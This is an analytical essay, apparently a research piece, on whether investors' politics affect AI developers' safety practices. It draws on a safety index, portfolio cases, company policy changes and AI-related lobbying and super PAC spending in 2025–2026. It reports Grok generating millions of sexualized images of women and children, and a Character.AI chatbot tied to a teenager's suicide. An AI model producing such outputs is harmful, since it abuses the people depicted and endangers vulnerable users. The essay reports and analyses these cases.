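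The table lists each company's results alongside its main investors or owner. The names of investors in the latest private rounds come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) and The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round*, and those for SpaceX come from Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

| Developer | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Main investors or owner |
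|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Amazon, Google, GIC, Coatue, Founders Fund, MGX, Sequoia |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, MGX, Sequoia, Founders Fund |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Alphabet |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Public shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg in control |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Chinese technology companies, state funds and public shareholders |
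| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | Alibaba |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | SpaceX, whose investors include Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Sequoia |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that started it |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated | ASML, Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia |

The index measures disclosure as well as safety. Companies control most of the evidence, and the institute could not verify what they said, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey and have the four lowest scores. The institute also acknowledges that focusing on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

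The institute also has a conflict of interest. Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, is an early investor in Anthropic, which ranked first. The experts grade independently, but the institute chose the indicators. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, against building superintelligence. Another covers the company's lobbying on AI safety laws. This makes the index partly circular as a test of investors' influence, because a developer that lobbies against a law to please its investors can score lower even if it tests its models as before.

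Both indicators belong to the information-sharing domain. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five domains puts Alibaba Cloud slightly ahead of Z.ai but doesn't change the rest of the order. The bias is real, but it doesn't explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI varies by domain. The two companies have the same grade for risk assessment and the same grade for existential safety. The largest gap is in governance and accountability, where Anthropic has a B and OpenAI a C. That domain covers legal structure and whistleblower protection, so the gap is more consistent with the view that founders and charters set safety norms than with any theory about investors.

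A newer rating looks at what models do rather than what their makers publish. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, do worst. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all release models this way and have low grades in the index. Once a developer has released a model this way, it can no longer block people from misusing it, whoever owns the company.

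### The same investors own the best and the worst

Peter Thiel's Founders Fund owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and in xAI through SpaceX. SpaceX is the fund's largest holding, according to The Next Web. The three developers' safety scores range from 0.65 to 2.66. Thiel's beliefs are the same in all three cases, so they can't explain why the scores differ.

Founders Fund has far more money in SpaceX, which owns xAI, than in Anthropic, and xAI has a much lower score than Anthropic. This doesn't show that hostile investors weaken safety norms where they have more money and so more influence. The fund started buying shares in SpaceX when it was only a rocket company, many years before it acquired xAI. Elon Musk also holds 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to Morningstar, so the fund couldn't impose its wishes on xAI if it tried.

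Andreessen Horowitz's investments are similarly spread across the ranking. The firm co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in spring 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round* (2026), and also has stakes in SpaceX and Mistral. Those developers came second, seventh and last. The firm has no known stake in Anthropic, which came first, but this seems to be weak evidence against the firm, because the gap between OpenAI and Mistral is about five times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

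Other investors overlap even more. Coatue, D. E. Shaw, MGX, Microsoft, Nvidia and Sequoia all took part in both Anthropic's February round and OpenAI's round that spring. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and had put a total of about $18 billion into Anthropic by November, as Lichtenberg reports. An investor who owns several competitors may also care less about which one wins and more about avoiding an accident that leads governments to restrict them all. This financial reason for caution would apply to investors of any party.

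Mistral is the best case for the view that investors hostile to regulation weaken safety norms, but the dates suggest that Andreessen Horowitz chose a company that already shared its views rather than changing the company's views. The firm led Mistral's December 2023 round, and Adekoya lists Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, as a member of Mistral's board. The Future of Life Institute found no full safety framework at Mistral and criticized its leaders for downplaying the risks of advanced AI. But Mistral had released its first model as a free download without built-in moderation in September 2023, more than two months before that round, so its founders evidently held these views already. Andreessen Horowitz may have reinforced them, and a more cautious director might have asked for a safety framework.

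### Too few developers for a statistical test

Suppose six developers had completely separate owners, and investors hostile to regulation backed three of them. There are (6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 20 ways to pick three developers out of six, and only one of them picks the three with the lowest safety scores. So even if investors had no effect, the three companies with hostile investors would have a one-in-20 chance of being the three worst. A researcher who would find it just as interesting if they were the three best would have a one-in-ten chance of seeing a perfect split.

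Real comparisons are weaker than this, for several reasons:

- A researcher can sort investors by party, by their view of AI regulation, by their links to effective altruism or by their government contacts. Someone who tries five unrelated ways of sorting has a 23% chance that at least one gives a perfect result in the direction they expected.
- Only Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, among the nine companies in the index, are Western developers that raised large sums from venture investors. Andreessen Horowitz invested in all of them except Anthropic, and by luck alone the exception would come first one time in four.
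- Developers copy each other's safety policies and hire each other's staff, so their records aren't independent.

More developers would make it much easier to rule out chance, but there aren't ten comparable ones with clearly separate owners. If there were, and their investors' politics divided them five and five, there would be 252 possible groupings, so the group predicted to be safer would have the five best safety records by luck less than once in 200 tries. Researchers could instead study ordinary startups, or follow one company over time and see what made it change.

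### Green patents and the party in power

The closest large study of how companies behave after investment is about the environment. In the last essay of a University of Leeds thesis, Wu asked whether companies produce more patents, and more green patents in particular, when their venture investors share the politics of the federal government. The study uses the 2008 and 2016 presidential elections, when the presidency changed parties.

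The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change. In an invented example, companies with Democratic-leaning investors go from 10 green patents a year before 2008 to 14 afterward, while similar companies with Republican-leaning investors go from 10 to 11. General trends affect both groups, so the estimated effect of political alignment is the difference between the two increases, or three patents a year. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

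Wu found that political alignment increased both total patents and green patents, especially after Barack Obama's election. The politics of the companies' chief executives didn't explain the result. Investors who supported the new president seem to have become more optimistic and less worried about policy changes, and their companies found it easier to get government resources. The effect came from companies that lobby and industries that depend on government.

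This is better evidence of influence than a simple comparison of companies, because the election outcome changed while the investors' own politics presumably stayed much the same. For the same reason, it doesn't show investors imposing their beliefs. An investor who cared only about money would also back more green research when a sympathetic government was about to subsidize it. Similarly, an AI investor might encourage a developer to do more safety work because the government rewards it, or less because the government no longer asks for it.

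### Eighteen notorious investments

The Midas Project's January 2026 survey of a16z covers smaller companies, where one investor can own a larger share. Johnston deliberately chose 18 notorious cases, fewer than 2% of the 1,076 companies that a16z's website listed two months earlier, according to the wiki entry *Andreessen Horowitz*.

The survey has no comparison group either. If 2% of the startups in any large portfolio did something scandalous, a firm with 1,076 companies would have about 21 scandals, whatever its partners believed. To show that a16z's politics matter, someone would have to search the portfolios of Sequoia or Khosla Ventures as thoroughly and find a clearly lower rate among companies selling similar products.

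Individual cases can still show what the firm will tolerate. In October 2025, through its Speedrun program for young startups, it invested $1 million in Doublespeed, which uses thousands of real phones to run fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertising as ordinary people's posts, a practice social media platforms forbid. Doublespeed called itself a bot farm in its promotional video, and its founder said in an interview that some supplement advertising of the kind he used to make should be "kind of illegal." If the firm did its usual checks, it knew what it was funding, which is evidence that it selected a company whose standards were already low rather than persuading one to lower them.

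Doublespeed also has little to do with how long a developer tests a powerful model. Character.AI and Civitai are more relevant, because both had to decide what their AI would do for users and both later changed their rules.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021 after leaving Google, which had been unwilling to release their earlier chatbot. Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in March 2023. The founders therefore already preferred to release quickly before Andreessen Horowitz got involved.

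In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of the company's chatbots. His mother sued that October. The main events afterward were:

1. October 2024: on the day news of the lawsuit broke, Character.AI announced new protections for minors and a pop-up message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a helpline.
2. December 2024: two Texas families sued, and the company introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers.
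3. May 2025: a federal judge let most of the Florida case go ahead and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.
4. September 2025: the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots.
5. October 2025: Character.AI said it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations by November 25, citing news reports and questions from regulators.
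6. January 2026: the company and Google agreed to settle with several families.

The company had allowed these conversations for about three years, and it announced its changes while under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and publicity. The timing suggests that this pressure prompted the changes, though the company might have restricted teenagers anyway. The ban also put little of its business at risk, because minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

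Investors probably had little to do with these changes. In August 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought the founders back to Google and licensed Character.AI's technology. Investors reportedly sold their shares as part of the deal at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, two and a half times the valuation at which a16z had invested. If so, a16z took its profit and left two months before the first lawsuit. Financial incentives are enough to explain why an investor in that position would put growth first, whatever its political convictions.

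### Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images. It had about 3 million registered users by November 2024 and had raised more than $5 million, some of it from a16z. Many of its models are small add-ons that teach a general image generator to draw one person, style or object. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) surveyed the site and counted more than 34,000 models for generating a "celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads.

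Users could also post bounties, paid requests for others to make something. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. They used an AI model to find requests for images of real people, and a person who checked each one confirmed 323. Most of the targets were female celebrities. A few users made most of these requests, and some requests were sexually explicit, which Civitai's rules prohibited.

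Civitai allowed models of real people but banned sexual images of them. This closely resembles a16z's approach to law, which is to punish harmful use and leave the tool unregulated. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, explains that users got around the rule by downloading a model of a person and another of a sexual act, combining them on their own computers and posting the results elsewhere. Civitai couldn't see the harmful use, so its ban did little to prevent it.

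An investigation by 404 Media in 2023 led to the first changes. The outlet's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes new filters added by Civitai and by OctoML, the supplier that ran Civitai's image generator. OctoML later stopped working with the site. In spring 2025, payment processors pressed Civitai to ban several kinds of extreme content and to stop letting people earn money from models of real people. Its card processor cut it off that May anyway.

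Days later, Civitai banned every depiction of a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the company had to finish within the week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act. But the American law concerns intimate images published without consent, while Civitai's ban covered even family-friendly pictures of film stars. Civitai could have kept those pictures and still obeyed the law, so the payment companies' demand better explains the breadth of the ban.

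Tensor.Art, a competing site for sharing image models, also restricted pornographic content and models of celebrities under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. There is no public sign that a16z asked for Civitai's ban or resisted it. If a16z did resist, the payment processors, which handled Civitai's revenue but owned none of its shares, had more influence than it did.

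The ban also moved some of the problem to Hugging Face, a much larger company with different investors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models there.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if competitors did not. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports.

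Anthropic gave three main reasons: tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors raced ahead.

The change came twelve days after Anthropic announced the $30 billion round that brought in Founders Fund. That timing fits the idea that new investors weaken safety norms, but it left a small shareholder very little time to get a major policy rewritten. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the revision and publicly took much of the responsibility for it, came from the same movement as the company's early safety-minded funders. He had co-founded Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's grantmaker.

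Still, if those funders had imposed strict norms, we would expect the norms to loosen by then, because their share of the company had become tiny. Other developers' behavior makes this explanation less convincing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta have no venture investors to please and no safety donors whose influence could fade. All four compete for the same customers and researchers, and some of their new policies explicitly depend on what competitors do.

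Investment partly drove the competition. Without tens of billions of dollars from investors, Anthropic's competitors could not have trained models fast enough to make a pause so damaging. But the competitive pressure would exist even if every investor had the same politics.

### xAI and Grok's sexualized images

Around New Year 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. It generated about three million sexualized images in roughly two weeks, according to 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I’ve Ever Felt*. Many appeared on Musk's social network X, where anyone could request them by replying to a photograph.

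Musk at first made light of the images and accused his critics of wanting censorship. On January 9, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. By mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters still got sexualized images from Grok in February.

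xAI announced its $20 billion round on January 6, in the middle of the scandal, which gave investors an unusually good opportunity to object. They went ahead, and none of the large ones publicly made better safeguards a condition. They had probably agreed to the terms before the scandal began, and an investor who withdrew could have been replaced. The investors included Qatar's sovereign fund, the fund manager Fidelity and Nvidia, so they did not share a commitment to techno-optimism. Musk's own dislike of restrictions is a simpler explanation for xAI's slow response than its investors' politics.

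The card companies that had made Civitai ban pictures of film stars didn't publicly threaten X, a much larger business. This suggests that payment companies restrain small AI companies more than large ones, and it leaves governments as the main outside check on a developer whose founder controls the shareholder vote.

One shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that SpaceX's listing documents had not mentioned the departure of many xAI co-founders, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX had already listed and raised $75 billion by then. The Future of Life Institute reported finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that tied its danger thresholds to release decisions.

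### Calls for a slowdown

The developers' leaders have also taken positions that some of their investors reject. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Dario Amodei went further in September, and Sam Altman and Musk backed his call. Founders Fund has a stake in companies run by all three, and Thiel regards coordinated AI moratoriums as a step toward tyranny. Altman backed the call only months after a16z helped lead OpenAI's largest funding round.

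These statements are good evidence that outspoken investors don't control what chief executives say about AI, but weaker evidence about safety norms. The Future of Life Institute noted that the earlier proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries stopped together under terms everyone could verify, and that nobody had offered to go first. According to Mowshowitz, the only part of its plan that Anthropic will carry out alone is letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

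A coordinated slowdown might even suit investors who disagree with the reasons for it, because developers could spend less on computing power while keeping their lead over smaller companies. Anthropic's call didn't deter buyers, since the company listed in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Buyers may have admired its caution, or they may have judged a slowdown unlikely. A developer that slowed down alone for several months and lost customers as a result would provide a much better test of what its investors would accept.

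## Investor money in elections and AI law

When investors help defeat a bill that would require every developer to test its models, even companies those investors have never dealt with can skip the tests. Investors' work on legislation also leaves better records than their conversations with founders, because lobbyists register and election committees report their donors. These records show fairly clearly what investors wanted, but rarely show whether the investors caused the result.

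### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophes, reduce the risks they found, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. If a violation led to serious harm, the state could have fined the developer up to a tenth of what it spent on computing power to train the model.

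Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill, and its general partner Martin Casado was one of the most forceful critics. According to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024), he called it the worst of more than 700 AI proposals then before American legislatures because it made developers liable. He said developer liability broke with 30 to 40 years of software policy but allowed that the change might be worth making for AI.

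Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In December Casado said that a venture capitalist has an obvious bias and shouldn't lead the debate over regulation. He added that "in that case I was actually driving the conversation."

Even if the firm led the debate, as it claims, that does not mean it decided the veto. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, which resembles the firm's argument for regulating use instead of development. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection conflicts with the firm's position, since a firm that speaks for startups would be unlikely to want a law that covered smaller models too.

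### What California and New York passed instead

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, tried again with SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the fine for a violation involving a model trained with $200 million of computing power could have been $20 million.

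Andreessen Horowitz's influence on SB 53 was mostly indirect. Wiener and Newsom knew what had happened to SB 1047, the stronger earlier bill, and SB 53 left out the liability that Casado had attacked. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had also appointed a panel of experts, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside checks. One of the panel's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, runs a startup that the firm had funded, but the panel asked for more oversight than the firm wanted. The firm's campaign against SB 1047 probably made SB 53 milder, though SB 1047's other opponents may have had as much influence.

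New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. The final version dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect in January 2027.

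The firm had opposed the RAISE Act by name. A month before Hochul signed it, Leading the Future, a super PAC that the firm helped to start, announced that it would try to keep one of the act's authors out of Congress. The timing is consistent with investors frightening the governor, but Hochul was also hearing from the rest of the technology industry. Matching California's law was also practical because developers could comply with both laws using much the same documents.

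### Attempts to override state laws

A federal law that overrode both statutes would help an opponent of regulation far more than a softer bill in one state. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's super PACs all wanted such a law.

Congress had already refused twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws. The Senate removed a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill in July, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill failed in December. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Midas Project says Andreessen Horowitz had pushed for the order, which set up a task force to sue states and put some of their broadband funding at risk. A president can't repeal a state's statute, so California's SB 53 stayed in force.

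By June 2026 Trump and congressional leaders were trying again to override state AI laws, according to an announcement by the advocacy group Demand Progress, published by Radio Free as *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026). Congress still hadn't done so by the November election. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged it politically untenable to override state laws without an equivalent federal standard. Andreessen Horowitz had by then also asked for a federal transparency standard, so its formal position was less extreme than the one they described.

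### Who funded the 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and said it had $100 million. Its backers copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded, and hired Fairshake's spokesman, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). Fairshake had spent $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) thinks such defeats probably made other candidates afraid to propose rules for cryptocurrency.

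The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. A later arm, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. It has the same structure, with a nonprofit called Public First Action and one super PAC for each party.

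The figures below for Leading the Future come mainly from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles federal filings. For Public First, the spending figures come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), and the rest come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and Citation Needed's *Public First*.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
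|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen ($25 million), Ben Horowitz ($25 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Public First Action (at least $23.3 million), Anthropic's staff (about $3.2 million) |
| Total that organizers announced | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Super PACs' receipts in filings | $80.8 million | About $30 million |
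| Spending for and against candidates | $37.6 million | $26.8 million |
| Money left | Just over $20 million after the election | About $1.3 million at the end of September |

Andreessen and Horowitz supplied about 62% of the money their network reported, and the Brockmans about 31%. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, so the network allied investors with an executive of an AI developer. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 through his firm, SV Angel.

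The totals that organizers announce are much larger than their super PACs' receipts. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's $140 million total included affiliated groups, some of which don't report their donors. Announced totals can also include money that donors have promised but not yet given. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reported that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected.

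Of the $80.8 million in receipts, $37.6 million went on campaigning for or against candidates and a little over $20 million remained unspent. That leaves roughly $23 million for other spending, such as staff, consultants and gifts to outside committees. Adding up each committee's receipts would give a larger total because it would count the same money twice whenever one arm of a network paid another.

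*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs favoring light regulation spent $27.9 million and those on the other side spent $44.4 million, based on Transformer's tracker on November 6, just after the election. The $27.9 million figure is almost certainly too low, because Hashim and Irwin had already counted $28.4 million three weeks earlier and total spending can't fall. It probably leaves out spending against candidates, since PaidForPolitics found $27.9 million in support of candidates and another $8.2 million against them. Citation Needed's total of $37.6 million also includes Building the Future.

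Public First accounts for $26.8 million of the $44.4 million. The remaining $18 million or so came from other groups, including Guardrails Alliance, which draws on technology workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which Democratic campaign staff lead. Even with this correction, the groups that wanted more regulation spent more than Leading the Future, which had more money but left much of it unspent.

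### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and had given $40 million by the election, according to Gage. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

Even with this condition, Anthropic's money can free up other donations for elections. Suppose a nonprofit wants to spend $40 million on educating the public about AI policy and $40 million on elections, but its other donors have given only $40 million in total. Without Anthropic's money, it would have to cut one program. If Anthropic gives $40 million for education, the nonprofit can spend the other $40 million on elections and still keep its promise to the company.

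Public First Action passed at least $23.3 million to its Democratic and Republican super PACs by the end of September. If it followed Anthropic's condition, all of that money came from other donors, most of whom it hasn't named. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized this secrecy. Some of the unnamed donors may be investors in AI developers, but the filings don't show whether they are.

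Venture investors gave most of the known money behind Leading the Future, while the most visible donors to Public First were an AI developer and its staff. But some investors favored regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving because he feared that a rich and ruthless group would silence candidates on AI. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same tactic in 2024.

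Andreessen and Horowitz's donations could reflect a strong belief in fast progress or an effort to protect their portfolio. They gave their own money, not their limited partners', which looks more like conviction than an ordinary business expense. But they could also benefit financially. If lighter rules raised the value of a firm's $20 billion in AI holdings by 1%, the gain would be $200 million. General partners usually receive a fifth of gains, in this case $40 million, which would repay most of a $50 million donation.

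Leading the Future spent $18.8 million to support Republicans and $10.6 million to support Democrats. That fits Andreessen and Horowitz's 2024 promise to back politicians who support startups, whatever their other positions, although both men had endorsed Trump.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. The winner was very likely to win the general election in November, so spending on the primary could decide who held the seat.

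The network's advertisements hardly mentioned AI. One in January claimed that Bores had made his money developing technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that deports immigrants. Bores, who used to work for Palantir, said the claims were false. In total, the network spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million on all their primaries.

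Bores, whom the investors behind Leading the Future had paid to defeat, came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Voters in the district probably got a representative whose views on AI were close to Bores's.

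It is hard to tell how much either side's money mattered. The attacks may have made Bores lose, or their publicity may have made him a contender when he had been little known. He lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent against him.

The network may have cared more about influencing other legislators than about this seat. If a state senator in Ohio decides not to introduce a safety bill because of what happened to Bores, the investors will have succeeded, but that effect won't appear in any filing. However, the senator could also have noticed that a rival network spent $15 million defending Bores.

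### A former partner's objection

Twelve days before the primary, John O'Farrell criticized the campaign in The New York Times. He was the first general partner that Andreessen and Horowitz hired, and he still calls some of the people behind the campaign friends. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, O'Farrell (2026) argued that Leading the Future was using its money to intimidate politicians instead of making a case for its policies. He thought the attacks on Bores were a warning to every other legislator to leave AI alone.

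O'Farrell also opposed Public First's spending for Bores. He said he understood the impulse, but that huge political donations distort elections whichever side makes them. He wanted the industry to pay instead for teaching politicians and the public about AI, for institutes working on job losses and safety, and for a serious attempt to cure cancer with AI. He accepted that bad regulation could cripple AI, but thought the way to prevent it was to earn people's trust. He predicted that voters would turn against candidates who took the industry's money.

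O'Farrell's essay is limited as evidence about safety norms because he discusses elections and doesn't address whether his former firm ever urged a company it funded to test less or release sooner. He also disclosed that he might give money to efforts to expose the AI lobby, so he was taking part in the political fight he was describing.

Andreessen and Horowitz don't appear to have answered him in public. The closest to a reply is a general statement that Leading the Future gave Curi in October. The group said that any federal AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety and AI's benefits "should be focused on building a broad coalition for action." By then, it had endorsed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

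That is a fair argument for supporting candidates in both parties, but it doesn't address O'Farrell's complaint about attacking a candidate who had written a safety law. Casado came closer to agreeing with O'Farrell in his remark about SB 1047, since he too thought venture capitalists should be one voice among many.

### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it had entered. It spent the most in South Carolina's Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

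Most of the network's winners had held safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses Fairshake's results to explain how such races inflate a super PAC's record. Fairshake's spokesman claimed it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending a small amount on a candidate who was going to win anyway adds a victory to the record and may earn some goodwill, but it is unlikely to change who sits in Congress.

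O'Farrell's prediction of a backlash seems to have come true, but other forces would have produced similar results. Party evidently mattered more than either network's money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the losing candidates in competitive races were Republicans. The Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, although they had the same donors and broadly the same position on AI.

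The polls are consistent with both interpretations. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue. But in NBC's exit poll, according to Gage, 56% described AI and data centers as a major or even crucial influence on how they voted. People can care about an issue when a pollster raises it without considering it the most important one. Much of the anger was also about electricity bills and construction, not the testing of models.

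The donors had begun to lose confidence before the vote. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving, according to Hashim and Irwin. In September and October the network even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. After the election it said it would continue through 2028.

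### Investors in government and the restrictions of 2026

Investors can also influence the law by advising a president or working for one. In their July 2024 podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz described a three-hour dinner with Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes Andreessen, who read out a Republican promise on the podcast to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and said they had "confirmed all this" with Trump. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, ending a federal requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government.

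This is the most direct link between an investor's stated wish and a change in what developers had to disclose. Andreessen and Horowitz may have encouraged Trump to cancel the order, but they didn't give him the idea. In December 2023, seven months before the dinner, he had already promised to cancel it.

Besides David Sacks, several venture investors and their associates then took government posts. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, the firm's managing partner, became head of the office that manages the federal workforce. Michael Kratsios, Peter Thiel's former chief of staff, became the president's science adviser. Vice President JD Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel was the largest donor to his 2022 Senate campaign.

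A list like this can exaggerate investors' power, because Kupor's office has little to do with AI model testing. The clearest case of that power is the December 2025 order against state AI laws, which assigned Sacks and Kratsios to draft a proposal for preemption. Both men also supported some safety work. The administration's AI plan of July 2025, which they both signed, encouraged developers to publish their models but also called for the government to test the most advanced ones for national security risks.

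Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the AI industry's early donations to Trump's side clearly gained it influence over policy. The center, which campaigns for limits on political money, counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the 2026 election to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. The timing of the donations alone can't show whether they bought influence or went to people who already agreed with the donors. Sacks and Andreessen had been publicly arguing for light regulation for years.

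In 2026 the administration was a much less dependable ally than its supporters had expected. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and its order in June led the company to take two models offline. No state had done anything as drastic to a leading developer. In October a new presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI's dangers and asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents.

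Mike Masnick concludes in Techdirt that Andreessen and Horowitz had wanted access and power all along, and that policy was an excuse. He points out that they complained at length about Biden refusing to meet them. But they also had many complaints about policy, and people commonly want both access and a particular result. They should also have been wary after their dinner with Trump. By Horowitz's account, Trump called AI "very scary" and said only that America had to beat China to it. Horowitz thought the government should regulate once real problems appeared.

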